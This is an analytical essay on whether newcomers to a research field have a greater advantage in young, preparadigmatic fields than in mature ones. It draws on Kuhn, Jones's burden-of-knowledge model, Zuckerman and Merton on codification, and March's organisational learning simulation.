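# Whether outsiders have a greater advantage in young research fields than in mature ones

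## Kuhn's claim about newcomers and the terms of the comparison

According to an old idea, people who come to a research field from outside are disproportionately likely to change it. The best-known version comes from Thomas Kuhn, who trained as a physicist and became a historian and then a philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that the people who give a field new foundations are nearly always very young or very new to it.

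He was writing about established sciences in trouble, where specialists have built whole careers on foundations that have started to give way. Plenty of fields aren't like that. Their members disagree about the basics, and there's no agreed foundation for anyone to be stuck on. Whether newcomers have the same edge there is a question Kuhn left open, and it matters to anyone deciding whom to bring into such a field. (AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, may be one of them.)

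### What a newcomer is new to

A *paradigm*, in Kuhn's first sense of the word, is a scientific achievement that a community accepts, for a time, as the basis for its further work. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's chemistry were both paradigms. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and unfinished enough to leave them work to do. It includes laws, theory, instruments and examples of the laws in use. Students learn the field by studying all of these together, which is why they seldom disagree about fundamentals once they become researchers.

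Kuhn used the word loosely (one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses), so in a Postscript of 1969 he gave the narrower sense its own name. An *exemplar* is a concrete solved problem, such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum, that students work through and later use as a model for solving others. He illustrates the point with Newton's second law, f = ma. A student who has memorised the formula still can't do much with it, because it takes a different shape in each application. For a body in free fall it becomes

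mg = m d²s/dt²

and for a simple pendulum

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen, l the length of the pendulum, θ its angle from the vertical and t the time. Students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then got stuck on the problems at the end. They get unstuck when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. After enough of this, they see physical situations the way the rest of their field does.

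Kuhn suspected that incumbents (the people already established in a field) may recognize such resemblances involuntarily, so they share more than a list of rules that they could choose to set aside. Newcomers don't recognize these resemblances yet, which can help or hinder them.

Research that takes a paradigm for granted is *normal science*, and a *mature field* is one whose members work this way. Kuhn describes the work as puzzle-solving. When a researcher can't solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the researcher, not the theory. Though it sounds dogmatic, this approach often works. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. People occasionally proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took the proposals seriously. In 1750 the mathematician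 Clairaut showed that the law was correct and the mathematics used to apply it was wrong.

Sometimes scientists lose patience with a stubborn failure, and the field enters a *crisis*. More and more of its eminent people work on the problem, each proposing a slightly different repair, until practitioners can no longer agree on what their paradigm is. Kuhn allows three endings. Normal science may handle the problem after all, the field may shelve it for a later generation with better tools, or somebody may propose a new paradigm, followed by a fight over its acceptance. His remark about newcomers concerns only the last case.

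### The sentence and its footnote

The remark comes near the end of the chapter "The Response to Crisis", on page 90 of the second edition. Kuhn writes that the inventors of new paradigms have "almost always" been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He reasons that such people are "little committed by prior practice" to the rules of normal science, so they are particularly likely to see that the rules have stopped working and to think up others.

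Kuhn repeats the claim twice later in the book, both times slightly weakening it from "almost always" to "usually". One restatement also adds the condition that the innovators' attention has "invariably" been on the problems that provoked the crisis, while they are only usually young or new to the field. Kuhn's newcomer is therefore someone already absorbed in the field's worst problem who hasn't spent years practising the old way of handling it.

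Kuhn had little evidence for the generalisation about youth, and he admitted it. In a footnote to the sentence, he calls the generalisation so common as to be a cliché. He thinks that a glance at almost any list of fundamental theoretical contributions will give "impressionistic confirmation", but concedes that the generalisation "badly needs systematic investigation". He cites one body of data, Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953), and finds it useful, but notes that Lehman hadn't singled out the contributions that rebuild a field's concepts or asked what special circumstances might go with productivity late in life.

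The footnote is only about youth. Kuhn cites nothing there for the other half of the claim, about people new to the field, so the evidence for it has to come from his case histories. The clearest case is John Dalton, the founder of chemical atomic theory.

Dalton was a meteorologist who wanted to know how water absorbs gases and how the atmosphere absorbs water. He took both for physical processes, whereas the chemists of his day explained solutions by chemical affinity and counted them as compounds. He finally turned to chemistry because he needed the relative sizes and weights of the atoms in his mixtures to explain why the mixtures came out uniform. He assumed from the start that in a truly chemical reaction atoms combine one-to-one or in some other simple whole-number ratio. Two French chemists, Proust and Berthollet, had meanwhile argued without resolution over whether substances always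 combine in fixed proportions. Both had impressive experiments, but Proust regarded as physical mixtures what Berthollet regarded as compounds of variable proportions. On Dalton's assumption the proportions had to be fixed, since anything else didn't count as a chemical reaction.

Dalton's case supports Kuhn's claim about newcomers but fits his explanation a little awkwardly, because Dalton had commitments of his own. Kuhn writes that Dalton approached the problem with a paradigm different from the chemists', partly because he had trained in a different specialty. Dalton therefore had two assets, freedom from the chemists' rules and a set of rules from another field, while a student fresh out of school has only the freedom.

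### Fields without a shared paradigm

Before a field acquires its first shared paradigm, several schools usually compete in it. Kuhn called this the pre-paradigm period, and his example is optics before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, there was no generally accepted view of light. One school thought it was particles that objects give off, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third thought it was an interaction between that medium and something the eye sends out. Each school emphasised the phenomena its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. Because writers could take nothing for granted, each had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century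 followed much the same pattern.

Kuhn says these people practised science, but their results didn't add up to science as we know it, and evidence of progress is very hard to find except within a school. Arguments over fundamentals also use up energy that a school could have spent on its own research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. The period ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that adherents of the others join it. From then on, the profession ignores the work of those who don't.

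A *preparadigmatic* field needn't be young. Optics was preparadigmatic for some two thousand years. Kuhn also exempts two groups of sciences from his pattern, so some young fields aren't preparadigmatic. The first group includes mathematics and astronomy, whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory. The second includes fields like biochemistry, which arose "by division and recombination of specialties already matured". The founders of biochemistry already had paradigms from those specialties. They were all outsiders in a sense, but a field that new has no incumbents to compare them with, and someone from a parent discipline may be about as well prepared as anyone can be. Outsiders' success in such a field would therefore be weak evidence of how they'd fare among competing schools.

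There is a quick argument that Kuhn's claim about newcomers should also apply to the competing schools. Kuhn writes that research during a crisis very much resembles research in the pre-paradigm period, except that the disagreement in a crisis is smaller and more clearly defined. If loosened rules let newcomers in during a crisis, a field with no common rules ought to be very open to them.

I think the right reply is that openness isn't an edge.

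Loose rules make a field easier for anyone to enter. Kuhn's newcomers had an advantage over incumbents because the incumbents were still attached to the old rules. In a field with no shared rules, incumbents seem to have nothing to be over-attached to, so on a strict reading, Kuhn's reason doesn't apply where there is no paradigm.

That reading is probably too strict, and Kuhn himself gave reasons to doubt it. In the 1962 preface he called his division between the periods "much too schematic" and granted that each early school has "something much like a paradigm" to guide it. In the 1969 Postscript he said that the early schools do have paradigms, and that the kind of paradigm changes at maturity. The mature kind identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a truly clever practitioner will succeed. Normal puzzle-solving can begin only with a paradigm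 of that kind.

With this correction, a member of an early school may have plenty of prior practice to be attached to, and someone who belongs to no school may see past it. But unlike in a mature field, rival schools already reject that school's views in their books, so dissent doesn't have to come from outside. The newcomer's remaining advantage would then depend on how committed members are to their schools, and on whether the rival schools share a mistake that only an outsider would notice. Kuhn's theory doesn't settle either question.

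In Kuhn's account, a preparadigmatic field normally takes some of its ideas from outside. He writes that someone who knows what it is to be scientific, but knows nothing of electricity or chemistry, could legitimately reach any of several incompatible conclusions about them, and that prior experience in other fields would help determine which. Facts need some body of belief to make sense of them. If the facts at hand don't already contain one, it has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from another science or from the metaphysics of the day. These outside ideas aren't necessarily good. The optical schools, for example, drew on Epicurean, Aristotelian and Platonic theory for centuries and never reached agreement.

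### Young, new to the field, new to research

The "very young" and the "very new" are overlapping but different groups. A graduate student of 24 is both. A physicist who takes up biology at 50 is new but not young, while a mathematician of 28 who has worked on one problem since the age of 18 is young but hardly new to it.

Young scientists and newcomers to a field are often expected to do well for different reasons. K. Brad Wray's *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent* lists some of the usual reasons for favouring the young. They are supposed to have more time and energy because older colleagues handle gate-keeping and administration, and some people think they are more creative. These reasons give little support for expecting a 50-year-old physicist who moves into biology to do well, but the physicist does have a weak attachment to the rules of biology, as a newcomer of any age can.

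The data also concern scientists' age rather than whether they are new to a field. Wray (2004), in *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields*, used the first 22 years of bacteriology to examine whether new specialties give young scientists better opportunities for significant discoveries. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time* describes an analysis of more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020, in which the ability to disrupt a field fell with age while "connective novelty" (roughly, new links between existing ideas) rose. By this measure, a 45-year-old chemist who takes up bacteriology counts as middle-aged despite being new to the field.

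The funeral in that title alludes to a remark by the physicist Max Planck, which Kuhn quotes, that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Planck's remark is about who accepts new ideas, which is easy to confuse with the claim about who has them. The two are separate, since older scientists could produce a field's new ideas and younger ones could be the people who adopt them. Kuhn's view of acceptance was milder than Planck's. He thought that some older scientists may resist new ideas indefinitely, but that most come to accept them in one way or another.

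Newcomers also differ in their previous experience. Beginners are new to research, while outsiders, such as Dalton, have trained or worked as researchers in another field. Baten (2025) suggests that beginners' lack of enculturation may be a strength, because they haven't yet fully absorbed the burden of existing knowledge, and that teams with many beginners may be especially disruptive for this reason. Outsiders have already absorbed a different burden of knowledge from their old field. They bring its methods and standards, along with habits that may or may not suit the new one. A finding that beginners do well would support the part of Kuhn's reasoning about weak commitment, but it wouldn't show whether bringing a paradigm from another field helps.

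The number of outsiders in a field also depends on where one draws its borders. In the Postscript, Kuhn insists that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject matter. These groups are small, typically perhaps a hundred people and occasionally far fewer, and the ablest scientists usually belong to several, at once or in succession. At that scale, a solid-state physicist who moves into field theory is an outsider with new exemplars to learn, because the two specialties share only the more elementary applications of the Schrödinger equation. If the field is physics as a whole, the same person is an insider. Narrower borders produce more outsiders, so it helps to check how a study defines an outsider before reading its results.

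### Share and rate

Kuhn says that nearly all the people who invented new paradigms were young or new to their field. An *outsider advantage* means that outsiders make important contributions at a higher rate per person than incumbents do. We can't infer such an advantage from Kuhn's claim without knowing how many outsiders there were to begin with. The same is true for newcomers in general.

In a hypothetical example, a mature field has 1,000 people, 100 of them newcomers, and a young field has 100 people, 90 of them newcomers. Each field produces ten breakthroughs.

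| Invented figures | Mature field | Young field |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 100 | 90 |
| Incumbents | 900 | 10 |
| Breakthroughs by newcomers | 3 | 9 |
| Breakthroughs by incumbents | 7 | 1 |
| Breakthroughs per newcomer | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Breakthroughs per incumbent | 0.0078 | 0.1 |
| Ratio of the two rates | about 3.9 | 1 |

Newcomers make nine out of ten breakthroughs in the young field, but each newcomer is no more likely to make one than an incumbent is. In the mature field they make only three out of ten, but each is nearly four times as likely as an incumbent to make one. Judging by the list of famous names would therefore wrongly suggest that newcomers have the greater advantage in the young field.

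In general, if newcomers are a share p of the field and make a share b of its breakthroughs, the ratio of their rate to the incumbents' rate is

R = [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Kuhn's "almost always" implies a large b, but he gives no figure for p. If b were nine in ten, and three in ten members of a mature field were very young or very new, R would be 21. With the same b, R would be 1 if nine in ten members were young or new. Kuhn counts people who are young or new, which makes p bigger than counting either group alone. Growth also makes p bigger, because a fast-growing field always has many recent arrivals.

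Another problem with young fields is that they contain so few incumbents. For the newcomers in the invented young field to match the ratio of 3.9 in the mature one, they would have to make about 97 per cent of the breakthroughs, and with only ten breakthroughs, that is hard to tell from 90 per cent. Moving a single breakthrough from the newcomers to the incumbents lowers the ratio to 0.44. Moving one the other way leaves the incumbents with none, so the ratio has no finite value. In the mature field the same changes give 2.25 and 6, which is a wide range, but both are above 1.

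The table also shows how each group's chances differ between the two fields. A newcomer's chance of a breakthrough is 0.03 in the mature field and 0.1 in the young one, so an outsider who wants to make a breakthrough should go to the young field, despite having no advantage over incumbents there. The incumbents' rate differs between the two fields by even more. Outsiders could therefore move to a young field in large numbers, do very well in it, and be right to have gone, even though its recruiters would have done just as well per hire with more researchers like those they already had.

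## Why outsiders might have an advantage, and what each reason predicts for a young field

Kuhn's explanation for the success of newcomers is that years of practice attach incumbents to rules that have stopped working. Other explanations concern what outsiders bring with them, how much they have to learn when they arrive, and who can keep them out. These explanations depend on different features of a field, and a young field may not have all of them, so one cause of an outsider advantage could be weaker there than in a mature field while another is stronger. Some causes help incumbents as much as outsiders, so they make the field more productive without giving outsiders an advantage.

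### Freedom from commitment

Kuhn gave his reason only briefly, but sociologists of science have said more about how commitment builds up. *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession* (Oromaner, 1981) collects several of their explanations. Warren Hagstrom thought that young scientists hold the accepted views more superficially than their elders, and so find it easier to take up new ones. Bernard Barber argued that older scientists resist new ideas because they have had more time to acquire preconceptions, high standing, specialised interests and ties to a "school", not because of ageing itself. Most of these come from time spent in one field, so Barber's explanation applies to outsiders of any age as well as to the young.

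Researchers in a field with no paradigm have less to be attached to, so the outsider advantage ought to be smaller. How much smaller depends on how attached they are to rival schools, and that attachment can be strong. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that the Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent in the mid-eighteenth century, lived to see himself the last of his sect except for one disciple.

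A more recent example comes from sociology, though Kuhn left it open whether any part of social science had a paradigm yet. Alvin Gouldner found that American sociologists were divided over structural-functional theory (which explains institutions by what they do for society as a whole) mainly by when they had trained. Those who had trained before or during the Second World War were on one side, and those who had trained after it were on the other. We'd expect roughly this pattern if people stay attached to whatever they learned first, whether or not the whole field accepts it. But the examples of Nollet and the sociologists are both about who accepts new ideas, so they aren't evidence about who comes up with them.

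Outsiders should therefore have a smaller advantage in a young field than in a mature field in crisis. Among young fields, their advantage should be larger where the schools are strict than where people move freely between them.

Kuhn may also have exaggerated how stuck incumbents are in mature fields. Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, reports that later historians mostly found gradual change where he had seen sudden breaks. In the long century around Lavoisier's chemical revolution, chemists made small changes and kept using old practices alongside new ones. In the mid-twentieth century, Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken had competing theories of the chemical bond, with different premises and tools, that turned out to be complementary. If incumbents can adapt this way, an outsider's freedom gives less of an advantage than Kuhn thought, even in the fields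 he was writing about. The advantage might then differ little between young and mature fields because it was never very large.

Even where commitment to the old rules holds incumbents back, someone who is free of it and sees that those rules have failed still has to find new ones. Kuhn says that the decision to reject one paradigm is always also a decision to accept another.

### Imported ideas

An outsider may already have ideas about which facts matter. Kuhn's account of early science explains why a field without a paradigm would need such ideas. When researchers have no theory to guide them, all facts look about equally relevant, so they collect whatever is easy to get, including what people in crafts like medicine and metallurgy already know. The natural histories that Francis Bacon inspired in the seventeenth century listed heating by mixture next to the warmth of dung heaps, which was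 far too complicated for any theory of the time to explain. The compilers also left out things that later proved important. Almost no early history of electricity mentions that bits of chaff, after being drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounce off again, because the bounce looked mechanical rather than electrical.

Kuhn thought that another science could supply the beliefs needed to sort facts like these, and an outsider who has worked in one already has such beliefs. Researchers in a mature field already use its paradigm to sort facts, so an imported idea has to displace an established one, which may not be necessary in a preparadigmatic field. The outsider's advantage should therefore persist in a young field, and it could well be larger there.

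But incumbents can borrow ideas from other fields by reading, and an idea that everybody has borrowed gives nobody an advantage. The electrical researchers of the early eighteenth century all drew on some version of the mechanico-corpuscular philosophy, which explained nature by particles of matter in motion, and they still produced almost as many theories as there were important experimenters. For outsiders to have an advantage, they must bring something that incumbents can't easily learn from a book. Kuhn's exemplars are a plausible candidate, because a physicist learns to see which problems are alike by spending years solving them, and a biologist won't acquire that skill by reading a physics textbook over the summer.

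John Hopfield seems to be an example of this. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in favour of outsiders, describes him as a physicist who entered neuroscience in his forties with no formal training in biology. He used mathematics from physics to show how a network of neurons could store and recall memories. The essay also reports that, in research published before 2000, people who crossed between conceptually distant fields produced work three times more likely to rank in the top 10 per cent by citations. But that figure doesn't separate young fields from mature ones. People who cross fields like this are also probably unusual already, so the crossing itself may explain only part of the difference.

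A worse problem is that outsiders can bring in wrong ideas. Mature fields have accepted tests that such ideas usually fail, but in a field without accepted tests, people may work on a wrong idea for decades. So I expect outsiders in young fields to have more big successes per person, but also more big failures, which a list of successes will leave out.

If outsiders' advantage comes from freedom from commitment, beginners should do about as well as outsiders. If it comes from what they bring from their old field, outsiders should do better than beginners, and their success should depend on which field they came from.

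The advantage from imported methods may also be short-lived. According to Nye, Kuhn compared scientific revolutions to the formation of new species in a 1991 lecture, with each new specialty settling into its own niche. The founders of a specialty bring their old methods with them. Their students then learn those methods as part of the field, so the next physicist to arrive has less to teach the people already there.

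### Less to learn

Outsiders also have to learn the field they're entering. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) gives the standard economic account of this. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower part of the field and work in teams.

Jones found signs of both in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at which people first patented rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Among inventors working alone, the chance of switching technological field from one patent to the next fell by about 6 per cent per decade.

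A young field has accumulated less knowledge, so outsiders should be able to enter it more easily. They might even learn all of it, which nobody can do in a deep field. Jones measured the depth of a patent's field by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents in deeper fields had larger teams, and inventors who had worked alone on them were less likely to switch fields afterwards.

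But people started at almost the same age across fields, though you might expect them to start sooner in fields that are much quicker to learn. In 31 of 36 technological categories, including furniture and nuclear technology, the average age at first patent was about 29. A patent one standard deviation deeper than average went with a starting age at most a tenth of a year higher.

Jones's answer is crowding. In his model people choose a field as well as how much of it to learn. The cost of an education depends on b × D, where D is the depth of the field and b is the breadth of it that a person learns. Once educated, the person has ideas at a rate proportional to

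A × b^β ÷ L^σ

where A stands for the opportunities in the field, L for the number of people working in it, β for how much breadth helps and σ for how much crowding hurts. People keep moving towards the better prospects until every field offers the same income. At that point they all buy the same amount of education, so breadth is inversely proportional to depth. For any two fields the numbers of people must then satisfy

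L₁ / L₂ = [(A₁ / A₂) × (D₂ / D₁)^β]^(1/σ)

Suppose, as an invented example, that two fields offer equal opportunities, the first is half as deep as the second, and β and σ are both one half. The first field ends up with twice as many people, and each of them learns twice the breadth. The greater breadth multiplies each person's rate of ideas by about 1.41, but the extra crowding divides it by the same amount, so people in both fields have ideas at the same rate.

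So a young field that everyone knows about may be no easier to succeed in, even if it is quick to learn. But the model describes an economy where people have finished sorting themselves, and that may not have happened yet in a new field. People who enter before most others do can learn it quickly without facing the competition.

Neither the model nor the age data includes the sort of person Kuhn had in mind. In the model, people choose a field at birth and never leave it. In the age data, Jones counted only people whose first patent came between ages 25 and 35, which excludes someone who took up inventing at 45 after a career in another field. A second education probably also takes less time in a shallow field, but Jones's data don't test this.

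Outsiders can catch up with incumbents sooner in a field that is quick to learn, but this alone won't carry them past the incumbents. It can raise R, the ratio of the outsiders' rate to the incumbents', towards 1 and no further. That could still make R higher in a young field than in a mature one, where ignorance is a bigger handicap. To do better than the incumbents, outsiders need something else, such as an imported method, which is easier to combine with knowledge of the field when the field is quick to learn.

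Wray found that middle-aged scientists, not young ones, made a disproportionate number of the significant discoveries in the early history of bacteriology. He argues that scientists have to work their way to the centre of a research community before they can get the resources that such discoveries require. This is evidence against the idea that easy learning gives beginners an advantage in a young field. It counts less clearly against an advantage for outsiders, because a middle-aged bacteriologist in those years could have been either an outsider or an incumbent.

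### Codification

Jones's measure of depth counts the amount of earlier work. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton thought the form of the knowledge mattered too. In a 1972 chapter, which Oromaner quotes, they defined codification as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations". Physics is highly codified, so a student can learn a compact body of theory and be ready to contribute while still young. A less codified field has a mass of facts and low-level theories that take time to master, so experience should count for more.

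Zuckerman and Merton also argued that where knowledge isn't codified, people find it hard to say what counts as a real contribution, and they pay more attention to who the author is. Younger scientists are less well known on average, so their work is less likely to be noticed.

Preparadigmatic fields are among the least codified, so this argument predicts that they are hard to enter. Newcomers have to learn such a field piece by piece, and their colleagues can't easily tell when they have found something. The field may contain less knowledge than physics and still take longer to learn per useful fact. Jones suggests that a Kuhnian revolution could simplify knowledge and so reduce the burden of learning it. A field without its first paradigm hasn't yet been simplified in this way.

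Outsiders, like young scientists, lack experience in the field, but they may have a reputation from another one. If people judge work by its author, a famous physicist could get a generous hearing in a field where nobody can check whether the physics applies. The part of the hypothesis about learning therefore predicts a disadvantage for outsiders in general, while the part about reception predicts one mainly for little-known outsiders.

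Studies of age have given the hypothesis little support. Zuckerman and Merton had data only from physics, where Stephen Cole had found that papers by physicists under 40 received as many citations as papers by older ones. They would have expected younger authors to do worse in sociology. But Oromaner took the articles that three leading sociology journals published in 1960, counted their citations in ten journals over the next decade, and found no difference in the average by age. Cole then compared six fields in *Age and Scientific Performance* (1979). Oromaner reports that young psychologists were about as likely to make important discoveries as young physicists and chemists, and that sociologists made their first significant contribution at about the same age as physicists.

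Oromaner thought this evidence was weaker than it looked, because citations are a poor measure of originality. In one study of high-energy physics papers, two-fifths of the references were perfunctory, and Cole himself had found that 42 per cent of the articles citing a classic paper of Merton's did so purely ceremonially. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't help Zuckerman and Merton much, because it would also prevent citations from showing that their hypothesis is true.

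A bigger problem is that none of these studies looked at a young field. Sociology in the 1960s already had textbooks and departments full of established researchers. Cole's scientists also all worked in departments that granted doctorates, so if obscure young sociologists had trouble getting noticed, his sample may have left some of them out.

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, a study of Nobel laureates, Jones and Weinberg (2011) found that the relationship between age and creativity varied much more over time than between fields. Within a field, it shifted as training and the frequency of theoretical contributions changed, especially in physics around the emergence of quantum mechanics. The state of a field at the time seems to matter more than which field it is. If so, comparing physics with sociology is a poor test of the codification hypothesis. A better test would be to follow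 one field as its knowledge becomes codified and see whether newcomers start to do better relative to incumbents.

### Weak gatekeeping

Sometimes incumbents keep outsiders out. Works in Progress argues that senior insiders control most funding, publishing and hiring in academic science, and that they favour ideas within the existing paradigm. By its account, interdisciplinary proposals are 20 to 30 per cent less likely to win funding than comparable proposals from a single discipline, and interdisciplinary papers take around 30 per cent longer to get through peer review. Reviewers also give higher ratings to studies that support the dominant theory, even when the methods are identical. (Some of the better evidence comes from what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies.)

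A field without a paradigm should have fewer barriers of this kind. According to Kuhn, scientists have usually founded specialised journals and societies, and claimed a place in the curriculum, at about the time a field first accepted a paradigm. Before then, specialists have fewer posts to protect. They also can't easily dismiss an outsider for misusing vocabulary that they don't agree on themselves.

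This predicts that more outsiders will get in, but not that each will do better work. They could easily do worse on average. Suppose 100 outsiders want to enter a field. Twenty of them each have a one in ten chance of a breakthrough, and the other eighty each have a one in a hundred chance. If gatekeepers admit only the best twenty, the field can expect 2 breakthroughs from them, or 0.1 per outsider. If everyone gets in, it can expect 2.8, or 0.028 per outsider. The field gets more breakthroughs, but the rate per outsider falls by nearly three-quarters.

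The example assumes that gatekeepers choose well, which the critics deny. If gatekeepers mostly turn away people whose ideas are unfamiliar, they may be turning away some of the best, and letting everyone in could raise the outsiders' rate. Gatekeepers can also hide good work that outsiders have already done. In that case, weaker gatekeeping would raise the number of important contributions on record without making anyone more inventive.

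Young fields may not be very open either. Wray's bacteriologists needed material and social resources, which they got by moving towards the centre of a network. In a very small field, the few people with money or a laboratory may matter more than any journal editor. An outsider may also need allies. Oromaner cites Nicholas Mullins's finding that clusters of colleagues who reinforced one another's interests played a significant role in the growth of theory groups in American sociology.

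Kuhn's link between journals and paradigms may not hold for recent fields. He limited it to the period before the trappings of specialisation "acquired a prestige of their own". A young field today can have a society, a journal and a prize committee while its members still disagree about the basics.

### Missing standards

Kuhn also gave a reason to doubt that outsiders do well simply because they think differently. In 1959, three years before *Structure*, he presented "The Essential Tension" at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. The Soviet Union had recently launched Sputnik, and the United States was anxious to find creative scientists. According to Nye, the usual view was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice and practise "divergent thinking", which departs from accepted opinion.

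Kuhn argued that even the greatest scientists design almost none of their research to be revolutionary. Normal research is convergent and rests on a settled consensus that scientists absorb during their education. This convergent work eventually produces revolutions, because scientists who know precisely what their theory predicts can tell when something has gone wrong. As they go on solving puzzles, the failures accumulate until they can no longer ignore them. The successful scientist therefore has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast, which is the "essential tension" in Kuhn's title.

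Copernicus seems to be a better example for Kuhn than for the case against expertise. He knew the old astronomy very well, and he kept epicycles (the circles upon circles that astronomers used to fit the motions of the planets) in his own system. Works in Progress says that he didn't need to understand epicycles thoroughly because his system made them obsolete, but Kepler got rid of them, with elliptical orbits, more than half a century later.

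A preparadigmatic field has no settled expectations for a result to violate. It already has plenty of divergent thinking, so one more unusual view may add little. Kuhn's argument predicts few important contributions from outsiders in such a field, and few from incumbents either, since they also lack a shared tradition. It is less clear from his argument which group would have the advantage.

Early schools can partly make up for the missing standards. Some of the electrical researchers in Kuhn's account believed that electricity was a fluid, which barely explained the known effects of attraction and repulsion. But the belief led several of them to try bottling the fluid, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. He quotes Bacon's maxim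 that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". If he's right, a newcomer to a young field might do better to join a school and pursue its ideas hard than to stay free of all of them, which counts against the argument from freedom.

Outsiders can also bring standards with them. Someone who has spent ten years in an exacting science knows what a convincing result looks like in that science, even if the new field has no agreed standard. The argument in "The Essential Tension" is therefore stronger against beginners and amateurs than against researchers trained elsewhere. How strongly it applies to trained outsiders depends on whether their old standards suit the new problems.

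### Observations that would separate the reasons

Several of these reasons predict that a young field will have many outsiders among its founders, whether or not outsiders have any advantage, so counting those outsiders can't distinguish between the reasons. It is more useful to compare outsiders with beginners, or to follow the same field over time.

| Reason | Prediction for a young field | Observation that would test it |
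|---|---|---|
| Freedom from commitment | A smaller outsider advantage than in a mature field in crisis, unless rival schools hold their members tightly | Whether the advantage is larger where schools are strict, and whether beginners do as well as outsiders |
| Imported ideas | An advantage that persists or grows, along with more failures, until incumbents learn the imported methods | Whether outsiders do better than beginners, and whether their success depends on the field they came from |
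| Less to learn | Easier entry, with outsiders catching up with incumbents but not passing them | How long outsiders take to make a first important contribution in shallow and deep fields, before and after a crowd arrives |
| Codification | Slower learning for newcomers, and less notice for those without a reputation | Whether newcomers' rate rises relative to incumbents' as one field becomes codified |
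| Weak gatekeeping | A larger share of outsiders, with no improvement in the work of each | How the outsiders' share and their rate change when a field acquires journals, grants and posts |
| Missing standards | Few important contributions from anyone, especially from people who bring no standards of their own | Whether outsiders trained in an exacting method do better than equally unconventional people without one |

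## Formal models of newcomers and entrenched belief

James March, who studied organisations at Stanford, built a small computer model in which newcomers can improve what a whole organisation knows, even though they know less than the incumbents. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) is about organisations in general rather than sciences, but the parts of the model have rough counterparts in a research field.

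### March's model

Reality in the model consists of 30 independent facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the organisation's 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organisation also has a *code*, March's word for its received truths, which starts at 0 on every fact. In a research field, the closest equivalent would be the textbooks and the accepted ways of working.

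Members and code then adjust to each other, round after round. Where the code has an opinion and a member disagrees, the member adopts the code's view with probability p₁. The code changes only in response to members who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with the code about a fact outnumber those who agree by k, the code switches to the majority's view with probability

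1 − (1 − p₂)^k

The parameter p₁ sets how fast members absorb the received view, and p₂ sets how fast that view improves. With p₂ at one half and a margin of three, the received view changes seven times out of eight.

No one in the model observes reality. Members adopt beliefs from the code, and the code is updated to match the beliefs of its best-informed members, including their mistakes. This continues until everyone agrees about everything, after which beliefs stop changing even if they are wrong.

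In March's model, groups ended up knowing the most when the code changed quickly and members adopted its beliefs slowly. A member who adopts the code's beliefs usually gains knowledge, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by drawing on members who disagree with it, and if members learn quickly, soon none of them do.

### Recruits who know less

March then added turnover to the model. In each round, every member had some probability of leaving and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. These recruits hadn't absorbed any of the code, so they were completely free of commitment in Kuhn's sense, but their beliefs were on average no more accurate than chance.

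More turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge. But where members absorbed the code quickly, a moderate amount of turnover made the code itself more accurate after 20 rounds. Recruits knew less than the old-timers they replaced, but the code already contained most of what the old-timers knew, and a recruit occasionally had a correct belief that the code lacked. Where members absorbed the code slowly, turnover only did harm, because there was already plenty of disagreement and the group lost knowledge when members left.

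March also modelled a changing reality, in which each fact had a 2 per cent chance of flipping each round. A group with no turnover eventually did no better than chance, while a group whose members each had a 10 per cent chance of leaving per round stayed moderately accurate. March warned that this result depends on how the organisation recruits. His recruits' beliefs were unrelated to the code, and he thought that choosing people who already agreed with it would lose much of the benefit.

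Turnover has less effect when reality stays the same. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the model using March's original program and found that the best rate of turnover improved knowledge by an average of 42 per cent in a changing environment but only 8 per cent in a stable one. The best rate there was only about 1 per cent of members per round. The group learned a lot without any turnover because its first members disagreed enough for the code to learn from them.

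If a young field is like the early rounds of this model, newcomers should add little to it, because the founders still disagree and already provide the variety a newcomer would bring. But March built in that variety by giving the founders random beliefs. Real founders may have studied together and started with similar beliefs.

The model's results also depend on how much the founders know. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model and varied the share of correct beliefs that members start with. Slow absorption of the code worked best when that share was at March's level or above, but fast absorption worked better when members started with many more wrong beliefs than right ones. Although this result concerns learning rates rather than recruits, it suggests that variety is worth less in a field where nearly everyone's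 first ideas are wrong, which could describe some young fields. March's exact figures deserve some caution because Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found disparities between his published description and the program that produced his results.

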